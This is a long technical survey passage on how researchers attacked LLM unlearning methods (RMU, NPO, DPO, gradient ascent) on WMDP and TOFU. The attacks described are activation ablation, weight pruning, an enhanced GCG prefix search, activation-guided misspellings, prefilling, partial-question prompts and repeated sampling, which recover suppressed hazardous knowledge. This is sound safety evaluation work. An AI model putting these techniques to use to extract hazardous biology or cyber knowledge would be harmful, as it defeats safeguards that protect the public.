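| A single direction, at every layer | 54.2 | 70% |
| Layer 7's direction, at layer 7 only | 56.7 | 78% |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer | 64.7 | 101% |

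The attacked model beats the original by 0.3 points, or about four of 1,273 questions, which is too small a difference to matter. The prompt format also has little effect on the result. When Łucki and colleagues used the model's chat format, ablation raised the score from 31.7% to 63.0%, compared with 63.5% for the original model. On WMDP-Cyber, ablation raised the score from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original. It therefore recovered 93% of a much smaller gap, about twice the share that Arditi and Chughtai had recovered.

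For this checkpoint, then, the unlearning probably looked deep mostly because an attack hadn't gone far enough. Ablating at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU had trained, recovered all the knowledge, but ablating at layer 7 alone did not. RMU's changes to layers 5 and 6 presumably disturb the activations in ways that don't line up with the direction at layer 7, so an attacker who removes only that direction leaves some of the disturbance in place. However, the two studies also estimated their directions from different prompts and token positions, which may account for some of the difference in their results.

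Researchers who ablate a single direction usually do so throughout the network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which uses the same formula to study how language models respond, removes its direction at all 80 layers of a model because later layers could otherwise add it back. This precaution is unnecessary against RMU after layer 7, because the later layers still have their original weights and were never trained to add the vector. NPO and DPO on refusals differ, since ablating any one layer in those models recovered little.

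### Doing without the original model

Estimating the directions this way requires the original model, which a real attacker would probably lack, so Łucki and colleagues tried to find them from the RMU model alone. They compared its activations on the hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text, using either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions. Ablating the directions found with Wikipedia raised accuracy to 52.5%, closing 66% of the gap, and ablating those found with MMLU raised it to 54.6%, closing 72%.

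This time the attack also lowered MMLU accuracy, to 52.4% with the Wikipedia contrast and 53.7% with the MMLU contrast. This is probably because the difference between the two averages now includes not only what RMU added but also whatever ordinarily distinguishes a question about pathogens from other text, some of which is information the model needs. MMLU questions have the same four-option format as the hazardous ones, so subtracting the averages largely removes the effect of format. This may be why they worked slightly better than Wikipedia.

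Another of their variants used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a collection of activations varies most. They pooled activations from the original and RMU models on hazardous questions, expecting the injected vector to account for most of the variation. Ablating this direction gave 53.7% with the chat format but only 34.1% without it. The same model and vector produced both results, so a poor score from one version of an ablation attack is weak evidence of how a slightly different version would score.

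A few outlier tokens can distort any of these averages. In Zephyr-7B, the marker that opens each text and the first line breaks have activations far from those of all other tokens. Łucki and colleagues measured distances among the first 1,000 tokens they had collected and discarded every token in the dataset that lay more than three standard deviations out, a step they call crucial.

*Compared to What?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small older model, the activation of the first token has a length of about 3,000, while those of other tokens have a length of about 87. In a text of 100 tokens, the first token contributes 30 units to the average, and the other 99 together would contribute only about 9 if they pointed in unrelated directions. If both models read the same texts, much of the error from the first token should cancel when the attacker subtracts the averages. This error is a bigger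 problem when the attacker compares two different collections, because the one with shorter texts has a larger share of first tokens, and the resulting direction may largely reflect text length.

The same tokens can make RMU itself fail. *Compared to What?* describes a first attempt at RMU on GPT-2 in which almost the whole update went into moving the first token's activation, and the model still answered every forget-set question correctly.

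### Pruning the weights that write it

Łucki and colleagues also attacked the weights directly. Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero. To choose them, they used a score called SNIP, which estimates how much a model's loss would change if a given weight $w$ became zero:

$$s(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|$$

They computed this score once on the WMDP forget set and once on MMLU, then pruned the weights that mattered for the forget set but not for MMLU. This method, called set difference pruning, came from earlier work on safety training.

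Pruning the weights that matter most for hazardous text can recover hazardous knowledge in an RMU model. These weights should include the ones that write the injected vector, since those largely determine what the model does with such text. The comparison with MMLU protects weights that the model needs for everything else. Pruning 0.9% of the weights raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 54.0%, which closed 70% of the gap, and left MMLU at 56.5%. With NPO and DPO, pruning more than twice as many weights recovered less or about the same.

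Pruning recovers less than ablation at every layer, perhaps because the deleted weights also had some useful function. This is close to Arditi and Chughtai's idea about repurposed neurons. Pruning is attractive in practice because it gives the attacker an ordinary set of weights to use or pass on, with no need to intervene while the model runs. Ablation can produce the same kind of file, since editing the weights so that no layer can write along the chosen direction has the same effect as subtracting that direction during each run.

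### Repeats by other researchers

Another group, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), repeated both attacks in the peer-reviewed paper *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. They mainly studied a side effect of unlearning, in which one word from the forget set can disrupt the model's answer to a harmless question. They used ablation and pruning to check whether their remedy made unlearned knowledge easier to recover. They averaged activations only after the first 40 tokens of each prompt, by which point they expected RMU to have begun injecting its vector.

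A student's personal research note extends ablation to a smaller model from a different family. duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, reports work from an undergraduate thesis on Gemma-2-2B. The results on WMDP-Bio from all three, with the gap recovered in brackets, are:

| Study | Original (%) | After RMU (%) | After ablation (%) | After pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
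| Łucki and colleagues | 64.4 | 29.9 | 64.7 (101%) | 54.0 (70%) |
| Dang and colleagues | 64.5 | 28.0 | 61.2 (91%) | 53.9 (71%) |
| duahaulaplanh | 58.8 | 25.6 | 50.6 (75%) | – |

The attacks behind the 2025 figures estimated directions from questions in the cybersecurity forget set, yet ablating those directions restored nine tenths of the lost score in biology. On WMDP-Cyber itself, the same ablation raised accuracy from 28.6% to 39.8%, compared with 44.3% for the original model.

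Dang and colleagues obtained almost the same biology result for Adaptive RMU, which scales the injected vector to the length of the original activation. Ablation raised that model's score from 29.4% to 61.4%. They also tested a variant whose target is the original activation plus a random vector. Ablation raised its score to only 50.4%, and pruning to 37.2%. It isn't obvious why this variant recovered less, since preserving the original activation in the target might be expected to make it the easiest version to undo.

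The note on Gemma-2-2B covers only one small model, has not been peer reviewed, and relied on another language model's judgments of which outputs were junk to choose the best direction. However, it includes a useful control in which ablating a random direction perpendicular to the estimated one left WMDP-Bio at 25.2%, slightly below where it started. The recovery therefore came from removing the estimated direction specifically, rather than from ablation in general.

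duahaulaplanh also found that the directions for biology and cybersecurity were very similar, with a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, and took this to mean that RMU had learned one mechanism for both topics. There is a duller explanation for much of the similarity. According to Dang and colleagues, RMU draws each entry of its random vector from between 0 and 1, so none is negative. Two long vectors drawn independently in this way have a cosine of about 0.75, because both lean toward the direction in which all entries are equal. The similarity would be high even if RMU had used a separate vector for each topic. It may also help a direction estimated from one topic to work on the other.

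To study how the model builds the vector, duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that a person can often interpret, and looked at which features contributed most to the direction. In the original Gemma model, these were general features related to topics like programming and statistics. In the RMU model, they included features for infectious disease and medical imaging. This fits Arditi and Chughtai's suggestion that RMU reuses the parts of the network that recognize the topic, but labels on such features are rough, and one small model is weak evidence.

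The defender has some freedom in choosing the direction. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tested a method other than RMU. When a feature related to the unwanted knowledge activates, this method pushes the activations strongly along a vector associated with that feature. Replacing some of these vectors with random ones did not make the unlearning worse. Li and colleagues had reported a similar result for RMU.

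Per-layer ablation has since become a somewhat routine test. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to models trained not to produce toxic text. It is a standard attack in that setting, whereas there was a specific reason to expect it to work against RMU.

### What the vector was covering

The recovered score of 64.7% contradicts a literal reading of RMU's loss and of the 2024 derivation that explained why GCG fails. If the activation of every forget-set token had become exactly $c\,\mathbf{u}$, removing the component along $\mathbf{u}$ would leave only zeros. The later layers would then receive almost the same input for every question about viruses, and the model would score near chance. The recovered score is possible only if the "small error" in that derivation still contains the information the later layers need to answer the question.

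Łucki and colleagues compared the layer-7 activations of different tokens in one hazardous prompt. After the word "virulence" appeared, the activations of most later tokens had cosines above 0.8 with one another, which did not happen in the original model. If each activation is the sum of one shared vector and a remainder unrelated to the other tokens' remainders, a cosine of 0.8 means that the shared vector accounts for 80% of the activation's squared length. The remainder accounts for the other 20%, so it is about 45% as long as the full activation. Although the shared vector dominates, the remainder could still hold plenty of detail about the individual token.

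This also suggests that the vector impairs the model by weakening the rest of the activation. Zephyr-7B rescales the activation to a standard size before each component of a layer reads the residual stream. A large injected vector makes up most of the rescaled activation, so everything else is scaled down. When the attacker removes the vector, the rescaling restores the rest to full strength, and the later layers can look up the answer as before. The recovery also supports the earlier explanation for why the logit lens and linear probes found so little.

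The attack probably did not transfer answers from the original model, even though the attacker used that model to find the directions. The attack ablates one direction per layer, and these directions are the same for all 1,273 questions, so they can't indicate that the answer to one question is B and the answer to the next is D. Further evidence is that a version of the attack that made no use of the original model still recovered most of the lost score.

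After RMU, Zephyr-7B's weights therefore still contained the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, and nearly all of it was usable. Multiple-choice scores can't show whether an ablated model explains a subject as well as the original does. Arditi and Chughtai's influenza question gives reason to doubt that it does, although their ablation was the weaker one and a single question is little evidence.

### The reply from RMU's side

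In the comment mentioned earlier, one of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the WMDP paper had mostly covered attackers who reach a model through an API, and welcomed an evaluation against a wider set of attackers. The team later commented that they had acknowledged the weakness to attackers with full access in the paper. Li and colleagues had reported there that fine-tuning an RMU model on the forget set could bring the hazardous knowledge back.

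The developer also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or was closer to a robust form of refusal. Researchers had by then extended the idea behind RMU to other kinds of harm under the name "circuit breaking", and the developer thought this might be the better description. Arditi replied that he thought of refusal as a classifier in front of a model that keeps its abilities, while unlearning and circuit breaking try to interfere with the abilities themselves. The evidence from Zephyr-7B suggests that RMU partly fits both descriptions. It stops the later layers from retrieving the knowledge, so a prompt that only persuades the model to cooperate won't recover it. But this happens only after something in the early layers has recognized the topic, and the mechanism for retrieval stays intact.

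A customer who can only send text and read replies through an API can't subtract a vector at layer 7, and the ablation and pruning results don't show that such a customer could get hazardous answers from a hosted RMU model.

That point doesn't help a developer who wants to publish a model's weights and hopes unlearning has made them safe. If that developer keeps the original model private, the relevant figures are the 52.5% and 54.6% that Łucki and colleagues reached using the RMU model alone. An attacker who first fine-tuned a substitute for the original could probably do better.

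## Prompt attacks built around RMU's topic detection

Ablation deletes the injected vector after the RMU model has added it. An attacker can achieve a similar effect earlier by rewording the right parts of the prompt so that the early layers don't detect the topic.

### A switch that one word can trip

Łucki and colleagues first chatted with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which answered questions on most subjects well. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, the reply began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon became nonsense. Questions about viruses and pathogens had the same effect, so the model seems to respond to vocabulary regardless of the user's intentions.

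Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured this sensitivity with 100 safe, expert-level biology questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones. The original Zephyr-7B answered 98% of them correctly and the RMU model only 47%, although the RMU model's overall MMLU score was only one point lower. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and only language models checked them, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

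The activations inside the model change abruptly. In the hazardous prompt where "virulence" made the later activations so alike, the change began at the word's first fragment, "vir", and the activations for the 22 tokens before it looked quite different. Łucki and colleagues compare this to a Heaviside step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and stays there.

RMU's loss encourages such a switch because it averages over every token in a forget-set text, including commas and words like "the". The model can therefore lower the loss by adding the vector to everything after the first clear sign of the topic.

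For a harmless illustration, imagine a developer who used RMU to remove knowledge of beekeeping and then tested the model with this question:

> Before opening a hive, what does a beekeeper usually puff into it?
> A. Smoke  B. Steam  C. Perfume  D. Flour

The activations for "Before opening a" are normal. The word "hive" triggers the topic detection, and the model then adds the vector to the activations of every later token, including the four options and the final token, where it chooses a letter.

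One word can also make an unlearned model answer a question on another subject incorrectly. In their study of random perturbations, Dang and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The RMU model's accuracy was 19% lower than the original model's. For six models trained with NPO, a simplified form of NPO, or DPO, the average reduction was 43%. Some of that reduction may be general damage from unlearning, but these models also seem to react to topic words.

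Persuading the model to answer doesn't turn off RMU's topic detection. Łucki and colleagues tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. This often works on models that refuse, but the RMU model still produced nonsense, even when given a long stretch of a correct answer. Diamant and colleagues tested two conversational attacks. One inserts a fake exchange in which the model has already agreed to answer anything, and the other leads up to the question over several turns. The RMU model scored 31.7% on WMDP-Bio with no attack, 30.9% with the fake exchange, and 26.1% with the multi-turn attack.

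### Searching for a prefix that keeps the switch off

The prefilling result shows why GCG's usual objective is a poor fit. Even if the search forced a helpful opening, the vector would still be present and the rest of the reply would become incoherent. This problem is separate from the uninformative gradients that Dang and colleagues described.

Łucki and colleagues therefore built an attack they call enhanced GCG, based on a method from *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) for attacking models trained to refuse. Thompson and Sklar had noticed that such models sometimes begin with the phrase the attack forces and then refuse anyway. The phrase can also be one the model would almost never use. For one harmful request, Llama-3-8B had about a 4 in a million probability of starting its reply with "Here", and the probability for "Sure" was hundreds of millions of times smaller.

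They solved this by fine-tuning a copy of the model until it complied with harmful requests, then searching for a prompt that made the protected model behave like the copy. The search can compare either the two models' output probabilities or their activations. Łucki and colleagues compared activations, and they didn't need to make a copy because they had the original Zephyr-7B.

Most of their other changes follow from how the switch works:

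| Standard GCG | Enhanced GCG against RMU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a suffix after the question | Adds a prefix before it | Later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens |
| Rewards only a target phrase | Also rewards activations close to the original model's | A forced opening leaves the vector in place |
| Scores only the reply | Scores the question's tokens too | The vector usually appears while the model is still processing the question |
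| Counts all tokens equally | Gives the earliest tokens twice the weight of the last | Once the vector appears, it persists |
| Looks at the final output | Looks at layers 5, 6 and 7 | RMU trained these layers, and later layers transform the activations heavily |

The new part of the loss compares the two models token by token. The original model first writes a continuation of the question. The first 10 tokens of this continuation serve as the target phrase, and the next 25 are further tokens to match. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the tokens of the question followed by these 35, and let $a$ be the prefix. Then

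$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}(a) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\lambda_\ell\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\left\lVert h^{\text{RMU}}_\ell(s_i \mid a, s_{<i}) - h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(s_i \mid a, s_{<i})\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $L$ contains layers 5, 6 and 7, and $|L| = 3$ is the number of layers. The two activations at layer $\ell$ come from the RMU model and the original model, and both depend on the prefix and on all the tokens before $s_i$, written $s_{<i}$. The weight $w_i$ falls in a straight line from 2 to 1 as the tokens go on, and $\lambda_\ell$ rescales each layer so that all three count about equally. In words, the loss is the average squared distance between what the RMU model computes and what the original would have computed from the same text, with extra weight on early tokens.

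This loss can fall even when a prefix only partly works, which is probably a large part of its advantage. Suppose a prefix stops the beekeeping model from detecting "hive" but not "beekeeper". The reply will still be gibberish, and the usual objective will barely move. The new loss will fall, because the tokens between the two words no longer have the vector. The search can then keep that prefix and improve on it.

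In Thompson and Sklar's version, the copy processes the request without the attack string, so its activations are a fixed target. Łucki and colleagues got better results when the original model processed the prefix too. Any prefix changes a model's activations, and giving both models the same text leaves only the differences caused by RMU's training. However, the target can then change as the prefix changes. A prefix that disrupted both models' processing of the question would also bring their activations together, giving a low loss even though neither could answer. The attack still rewards the target phrase, which should limit this problem.

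They also required a prefix of at least 100 tokens and dropped a penalty that Thompson and Sklar had used to make attack strings look like ordinary writing. They first found a prefix for an easier prompt, then used it as the starting point when searching for prefixes for harder ones.

They optimized the attack on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the RMU model answered incorrectly, then placed the resulting prefix before every question in the test. WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%, closing 70% of the gap between the RMU model and the original. The six questions can account for at most half a percentage point of that rise. As with ablation, the change can't supply the answers because it is the same for every question. On WMDP-Cyber, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.3%, closing about half of a smaller gap.

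Standard GCG failed when Li and colleagues tested it, but they used a different model and measured success differently than Łucki and colleagues did. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show how much each change to GCG contributed, and Łucki and colleagues don't report a test that removes the changes one at a time.

### A rerun that recovered much less

Diamant and colleagues reran enhanced GCG in 2026, using the official code on the same public RMU checkpoint. Accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.4%, closing 14% of the gap. On an RMU version of Llama-3-8B that they trained, it rose from 25.0% to 28.1%. They concluded that RMU is much more robust than the four other methods they tested.

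That conclusion can't be right for the Zephyr checkpoint if "robust" means the knowledge is gone, because ablation had already restored the full score on the same weights. The Llama result is harder to interpret because RMU may have damaged that model too badly for any prompt to help. Its MMLU score had fallen from 60.1% to 40.2%.

The result was probably weaker partly because the settings Diamant and colleagues list include the penalty for unnatural text, which Łucki and colleagues had dropped. The penalty rules out many strings that might otherwise have worked. The choice of questions and chance in the search may also have mattered. The code could find good prefixes, since it raised an NPO version of Zephyr-7B from 25.3% to 51.7%.

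How well a prefix works also depends on small changes in how the attacker presents the question. With one prefix that Łucki and colleagues found, the model scored 51.4% with its chat format and 31.2% without it. A failed run of enhanced GCG is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even though the attack was designed for RMU.

### Blind and informed misspellings

The same researchers tried a simpler way to hide the topic. RMU changes only early layers, which deal largely with surface features such as spelling, so the researchers thought unusual spellings might evade the detector. A stray character inside a word splits the word into unfamiliar tokens.

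First they inserted characters at regular intervals, without looking at the model. They tried 13 kinds of insertion at six spacings, from every character to every fifteenth. The RMU model became somewhat more willing to discuss forbidden subjects, but its WMDP-Bio score hardly changed.

Blind insertion has to disguise every trigger word, because a single readable one is enough to activate the switch. If a question has five trigger words and a regular pattern has a 60% chance of disguising each, it will disguise all five only about 8% of the time. Closer spacing disguises more trigger words, but it also garbles the rest of the question, which the model needs in order to answer.

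Łucki and colleagues then used the model's own activations to decide where to put the changes. Their procedure works on one question at a time:

1. Run the question through the RMU model and record each token's activation after layer 7.
2. Compute the cosine between each activation and the estimated direction of the injected vector, which they found by difference in means as they had for ablation.
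3. Find the first token whose cosine is above a chosen threshold. Split it with a space, or put a symbol in front of it if it is a single character.
4. Repeat with the altered question until no token is above the threshold or the procedure reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

In the beekeeping question, the procedure would leave "Before opening a" unchanged and might turn "hive" into "hi ve". If that split was enough, the tokens up to "beekeeper" would lose the vector without being changed, and "beekeeper" would be the next word to split. Working from left to right matters because a token's high cosine can be due entirely to an earlier trigger.

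With a threshold of 0.5, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. A fair comparison uses the altered text for both models, since misspellings can make a question harder for any model. The small difference means that RMU had almost no remaining effect on which answer letters the model chose.

This is the study's clearest evidence that knowing the mechanism makes an attack work. Both versions disguise words with stray characters and spaces, and neither uses the correct answers. They differ in where they make the changes, although the informed version also has the advantage of checking each change and retrying if it fails.

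The threshold sets a trade-off, which shows up in another measurement. Łucki and colleagues had the original model write 50 tokens after each unaltered question, then measured how surprising the RMU model found that text when it came after the altered question. They used perplexity, which would be 20 for a model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20:

| Cosine threshold | RMU model's perplexity |
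|---|---|
| No alterations | 2,372.6 |
| 0.8 | 212.6 |
| 0.6 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.4 | 22.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.6 |

A high threshold leaves some of the vector in place, while a very low one probably makes the procedure alter words unrelated to the switch. The lowest perplexity is still around 16 times the original model's. Some of that may come from the spelling alone, because a model that has just processed "hi ve" may well predict "hi ve" again, while the text being scored has the normal spelling.

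Łucki and colleagues also gave the altered questions to their NPO and DPO models, without rerunning the procedure for them, and report that both revealed more knowledge than before. This result, like the "SARS-CoV-2" test, suggests that those models also depend partly on recognizing familiar words. It doesn't show that the placement mattered for them, which would require testing them on the blind misspellings too.

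Accuracy also improved by up to 29% on an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open model. This matters for companies that keep their weights private, because the procedure needs access to an RMU model's activations but produces ordinary text. An attacker could prepare questions on a public RMU model and send them to a hosted one, although results from two models by the same developers are weak evidence that this would work in general.

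### Correct letters and broken sentences

Ablation made the RMU model's writing coherent again, but a prefix may not, even when it recovers many correct answers. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 prefixes of varying quality from their searches. They put each before WMDP-Bio questions, had the RMU model generate 50 tokens, and used the original model to measure the perplexity of the output. Low perplexity meant that the original model assigned the text a high probability.

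Among prefixes that scored below 40%, the more accurate ones gave more plausible text. This pattern did not hold above 40%, and with the chat format the most accurate prefixes did not give the most plausible text. The prefixes with the lowest perplexity varied widely in accuracy, and many of them made the model answer fluently and confidently but often wrongly.

A prefix can restore correct multiple-choice answers without restoring coherent sentences because forced-choice scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters. If the most likely next token is a blank line and "A" has a probability of only 0.1%, the model still gets the beekeeping question right as long as B, C and D are less likely. Some of the injected vector could remain at the prompt's last token without changing how the four letters rank.

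A written answer involves many more steps at which RMU's topic detection can be triggered. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so a topical word in the reply can trigger detection again. That leads to worse text and perhaps to more topical words, which is how Łucki and colleagues explain the gradual collapse of the reply about bacteria. If each new token had a 2% chance of triggering detection, only about 36% of replies would reach 50 tokens without triggering it, and fewer than 2% would reach 200. Enhanced GCG checks only 35 tokens of continuation for each of its training questions.

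Fluent wrong answers need a different explanation. A prefix may distract the model from connecting the question with its subject. The switch would then stay off, but the model would fail to retrieve the relevant facts. The drifting target in enhanced GCG's loss would do little to discourage such prefixes.

The informed misspellings seem to avoid both problems, at least in the one example that Łucki and colleagues print. The model responded to the unaltered question with gibberish, but it answered the altered version correctly and went on to write a sensible quiz question about cell division.

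Whether an attack recovers answer letters or coherent sentences affects how researchers should judge it. Judging prefixes by whether they produce a coherent, cooperative reply would reject some of the most accurate ones and accept others that recovered very little. But a would-be attacker needs coherent text, and RMU holds up better by that standard. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares the length of an answer with the length of the shortest prompt found to produce it, and reports that hazardous answers were harder to extract from the RMU model than from the original. However, if RMU causes the search to miss shorter prompts, this measure will make the knowledge seem harder to reach than it is.

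## Attacks on gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training

Ablation, enhanced GCG and informed misspellings worked on RMU because each could target one vector that appears at an early layer once the model detects a topic. Gradient ascent, NPO and DPO give an attacker no such target. Their losses constrain only the model's output probabilities, so training can spread the change over many layers, with no single direction accounting for all of it.

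Gradient ascent may leave the targeted knowledge in the model. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of the field that gradient ascent starts a new course of training rather than reversing the original, and that it leaves most of the model's internal representations intact. The loss controls how improbable certain answers become after certain prompts, so an attacker who wants to reach those representations has to work from that.

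### What RMU's attacks recover here

Łucki and colleagues ran most of their attacks on all three of their unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. For NPO and DPO, they removed the parts of enhanced GCG they had designed for RMU: the extra weight on early tokens, the focus on layers 5 to 7, and the matching of activations on the question itself. The attack still searched for a prefix that made the model's activations resemble those of the original Zephyr-7B, but only over the 25 tokens after the target phrase. They used the same ablation method as before, with a separate direction for each layer.

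| Attack | NPO, WMDP-Bio (%) | Gap recovered | DPO, WMDP-Bio (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 0% | 27.9 | 0% |
| Logit lens | 38.6 | 26% | 48.2 | 56% |
| Pruning | 40.4 | 31% | 50.4 | 62% |
| Ablation at every layer | 45.1 | 45% | 50.7 | 62% |
| Enhanced GCG | 46.0 | 47% | 49.0 | 58% |

None of these attacks recovered much more than 60% of the gap, whereas ablation recovered all of it for RMU. Łucki and colleagues also tried ablating one layer at a time, testing five layers spread through the network. Ablating layer 15 worked best, but accuracy reached at most 38%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. They infer that every layer can detect dangerous inputs to some extent. The layers may also each contribute a small part of the change in output without detecting anything in particular.

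Ablation also harmed these models more than the RMU model, whose MMLU score did not fall. It lowered the NPO model's score from 52.1% to 45.6% and the DPO model's from 49.7% to 46.7%. In the NPO model trained to forget cybersecurity, ablation at every layer reduced MMLU to 25.6%, which is chance level. Ablating one direction at layer 15 left MMLU at 55.4% but raised WMDP-Cyber only from 32.7% to 35.0%. The estimated direction in the NPO and DPO models evidently overlaps with activity that the models need, whereas RMU added a vector that its model could do without.

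An attacker who lacked the original model reached an accuracy about ten points lower against RMU, but no lower against NPO or DPO. Łucki and colleagues found directions without the original model by contrasting hazardous questions with other text. Ablating directions from a contrast with Wikipedia text brought the NPO model to 49.4%, and ablating those from a contrast with MMLU questions brought the DPO model to 56.1%. In the same set of results, directions found with the original model gave 45.7% for NPO and 56.1% for DPO. The main results give 50.7% for what appears to be the same attack on DPO, more than five points lower, so small differences between attacks in the table above mean little.

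### Deep unlearning or damage?

Every attack in the table recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the DPO model. Łucki and colleagues take this as a sign of "deep unlearning" and suggest that gradient ascent might be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights. They add that their version of NPO damaged general ability more than RMU did.

That caveat suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that NPO damaged the model's general ability. The model's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, and a damaged model can't return to its original WMDP-Bio score however well an attack removes the suppression. NPO reduced the model's margin above chance on MMLU by 18%. If it reduced the margin in biology by the same share, a perfect attack would reach about 57% instead of 64.4%, and enhanced GCG would have closed 59% of the gap, not 47%.

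The same correction makes DPO look even weaker. The DPO model had lost more on MMLU than the NPO model, so its ceiling would be about 54%, and ablation would have covered 86% of the distance to it. General damage therefore can't explain why NPO resisted ablation better than DPO, but damage confined to biology might. An overall MMLU score would not show such damage, just as it did not show RMU's effect on virology.

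Łucki and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times higher for NPO than for DPO, and three passes over the data instead of two. They set NPO's $\beta$ to 0.05. At that value, the weight $W$ on each update is still 0.94 when an answer has fallen to a tenth of its old probability, so this NPO behaved almost like plain gradient ascent. Early runs without a retain term had collapsed. The comparison therefore reflects how aggressively each model was trained as much as which loss was used.

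Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, examined another NPO version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 26% on WMDP-Bio. It produced gibberish when asked open-ended questions about the same material. When they added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. They call this over-forgetting. The gibberish looks like damage, but the steady preference for the apology looks more like a tendency to avoid anything that resembles an answer, which is another form of suppression.

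In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous scores of all three models. This is hard to reconcile with deep removal, since any damage must have been shallow enough for that training to repair too. NPO's removal probably looked deep mostly because the attacks were poorly suited to it. A 2026 rerun of enhanced GCG, described earlier, brought a different NPO model's score to 51.7%.

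### Prompting with part of a question

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular answers after particular prompts. When the forget set consists of questions and answers, as in TOFU, every prompt is a whole question, so the loss doesn't include prompts that contain only part of a question.

Ren and colleagues describe an attack by Schwarzschild and colleagues on a TOFU model trained with gradient ascent. The model usually makes up an answer when asked a full question from the forget set, but it can still produce the correct answer when given only part of the question.

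Suppose a TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on May 25, 1930, and the answer is Moshe Ben-David, one of the benchmark's invented writers. Unlearning makes that name improbable after the question. An attacker might instead type only "born in Tel Aviv on May 25, 1930, the author" and let the model complete the sentence. The original model linked the date to the name, so either prompt could elicit the name before unlearning, but unlearning trained the model only on the question. Some of the suppression will carry over to similar prompts, so the attacker needs a fragment that differs enough from the question to avoid this suppression but still identifies the author.

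This fits with other evidence that models treat forget-set text as a cue. Ren and colleagues describe the gradient ascent loss as an instruction to make more errors whenever the forgotten text is in the prompt, and they cite two findings. When researchers put a forget-set question next to an ordinary one, the model often failed at the ordinary one too. And in an unlearned TOFU model, the internal representations of questions about the forgotten authors had moved away from those of all other questions, while questions about the retained authors stayed close to questions about authors the model had never seen. A model that had really forgotten an author should process questions about that author like questions about one it had never seen, but this model still processed them differently.

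Automated searches also exploit the cue. Ren and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues used GCG suffixes to recover 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the unlearned model's weights. GCG needs gradients, so the suffixes presumably came from a search on another model. Another group found that larger models were more vulnerable to this kind of attack. The 54% figure is hard to compare with the gap recovered on WMDP-Bio because the studies used different tests and defined "recovered" differently.

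### Asking many times

Most unlearning benchmarks test a model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Deployed models usually sample each token according to its probability. An answer that unlearning has made unlikely will never appear under greedy decoding, but it may appear under sampling if someone asks the same question enough times.

If the forbidden answer has probability $q$ and each reply is independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ replies is

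$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If an answer has a 2% probability in each reply, the chance that it appears at least once in 50 replies is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. With 200 replies, the chance is about 98%.

The losses give two reasons to expect such leftovers. One is that NPO's updates shrink as an answer becomes less probable, so training may leave it at a few percent. The other reason applies to gradient ascent as well. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens:

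$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training can lower this sum by making only the first revealing token improbable. Reisizadeh and colleagues observed that once sampling happened to produce the first sensitive token, the model became highly confident about the ones that followed.

Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing reply out of $k$:

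$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how much reply $j$ gives away. When every reply either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is the chance of at least one leak. Taking just $k$ replies per question would give a noisy estimate, so Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled $n = 200$ and calculated how many of the possible groups of $k$ contain a leak. If $c$ of the replies leak, the estimate is

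$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On TOFU they used a small Llama model, and a second model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. These are the averages over the forget-set questions, with sampling unrestricted:

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
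| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The result for the retrained model considerably weakens that conclusion. This model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries. Many TOFU questions ask for something like a profession or a genre, so 128 guesses will often include the right answer.

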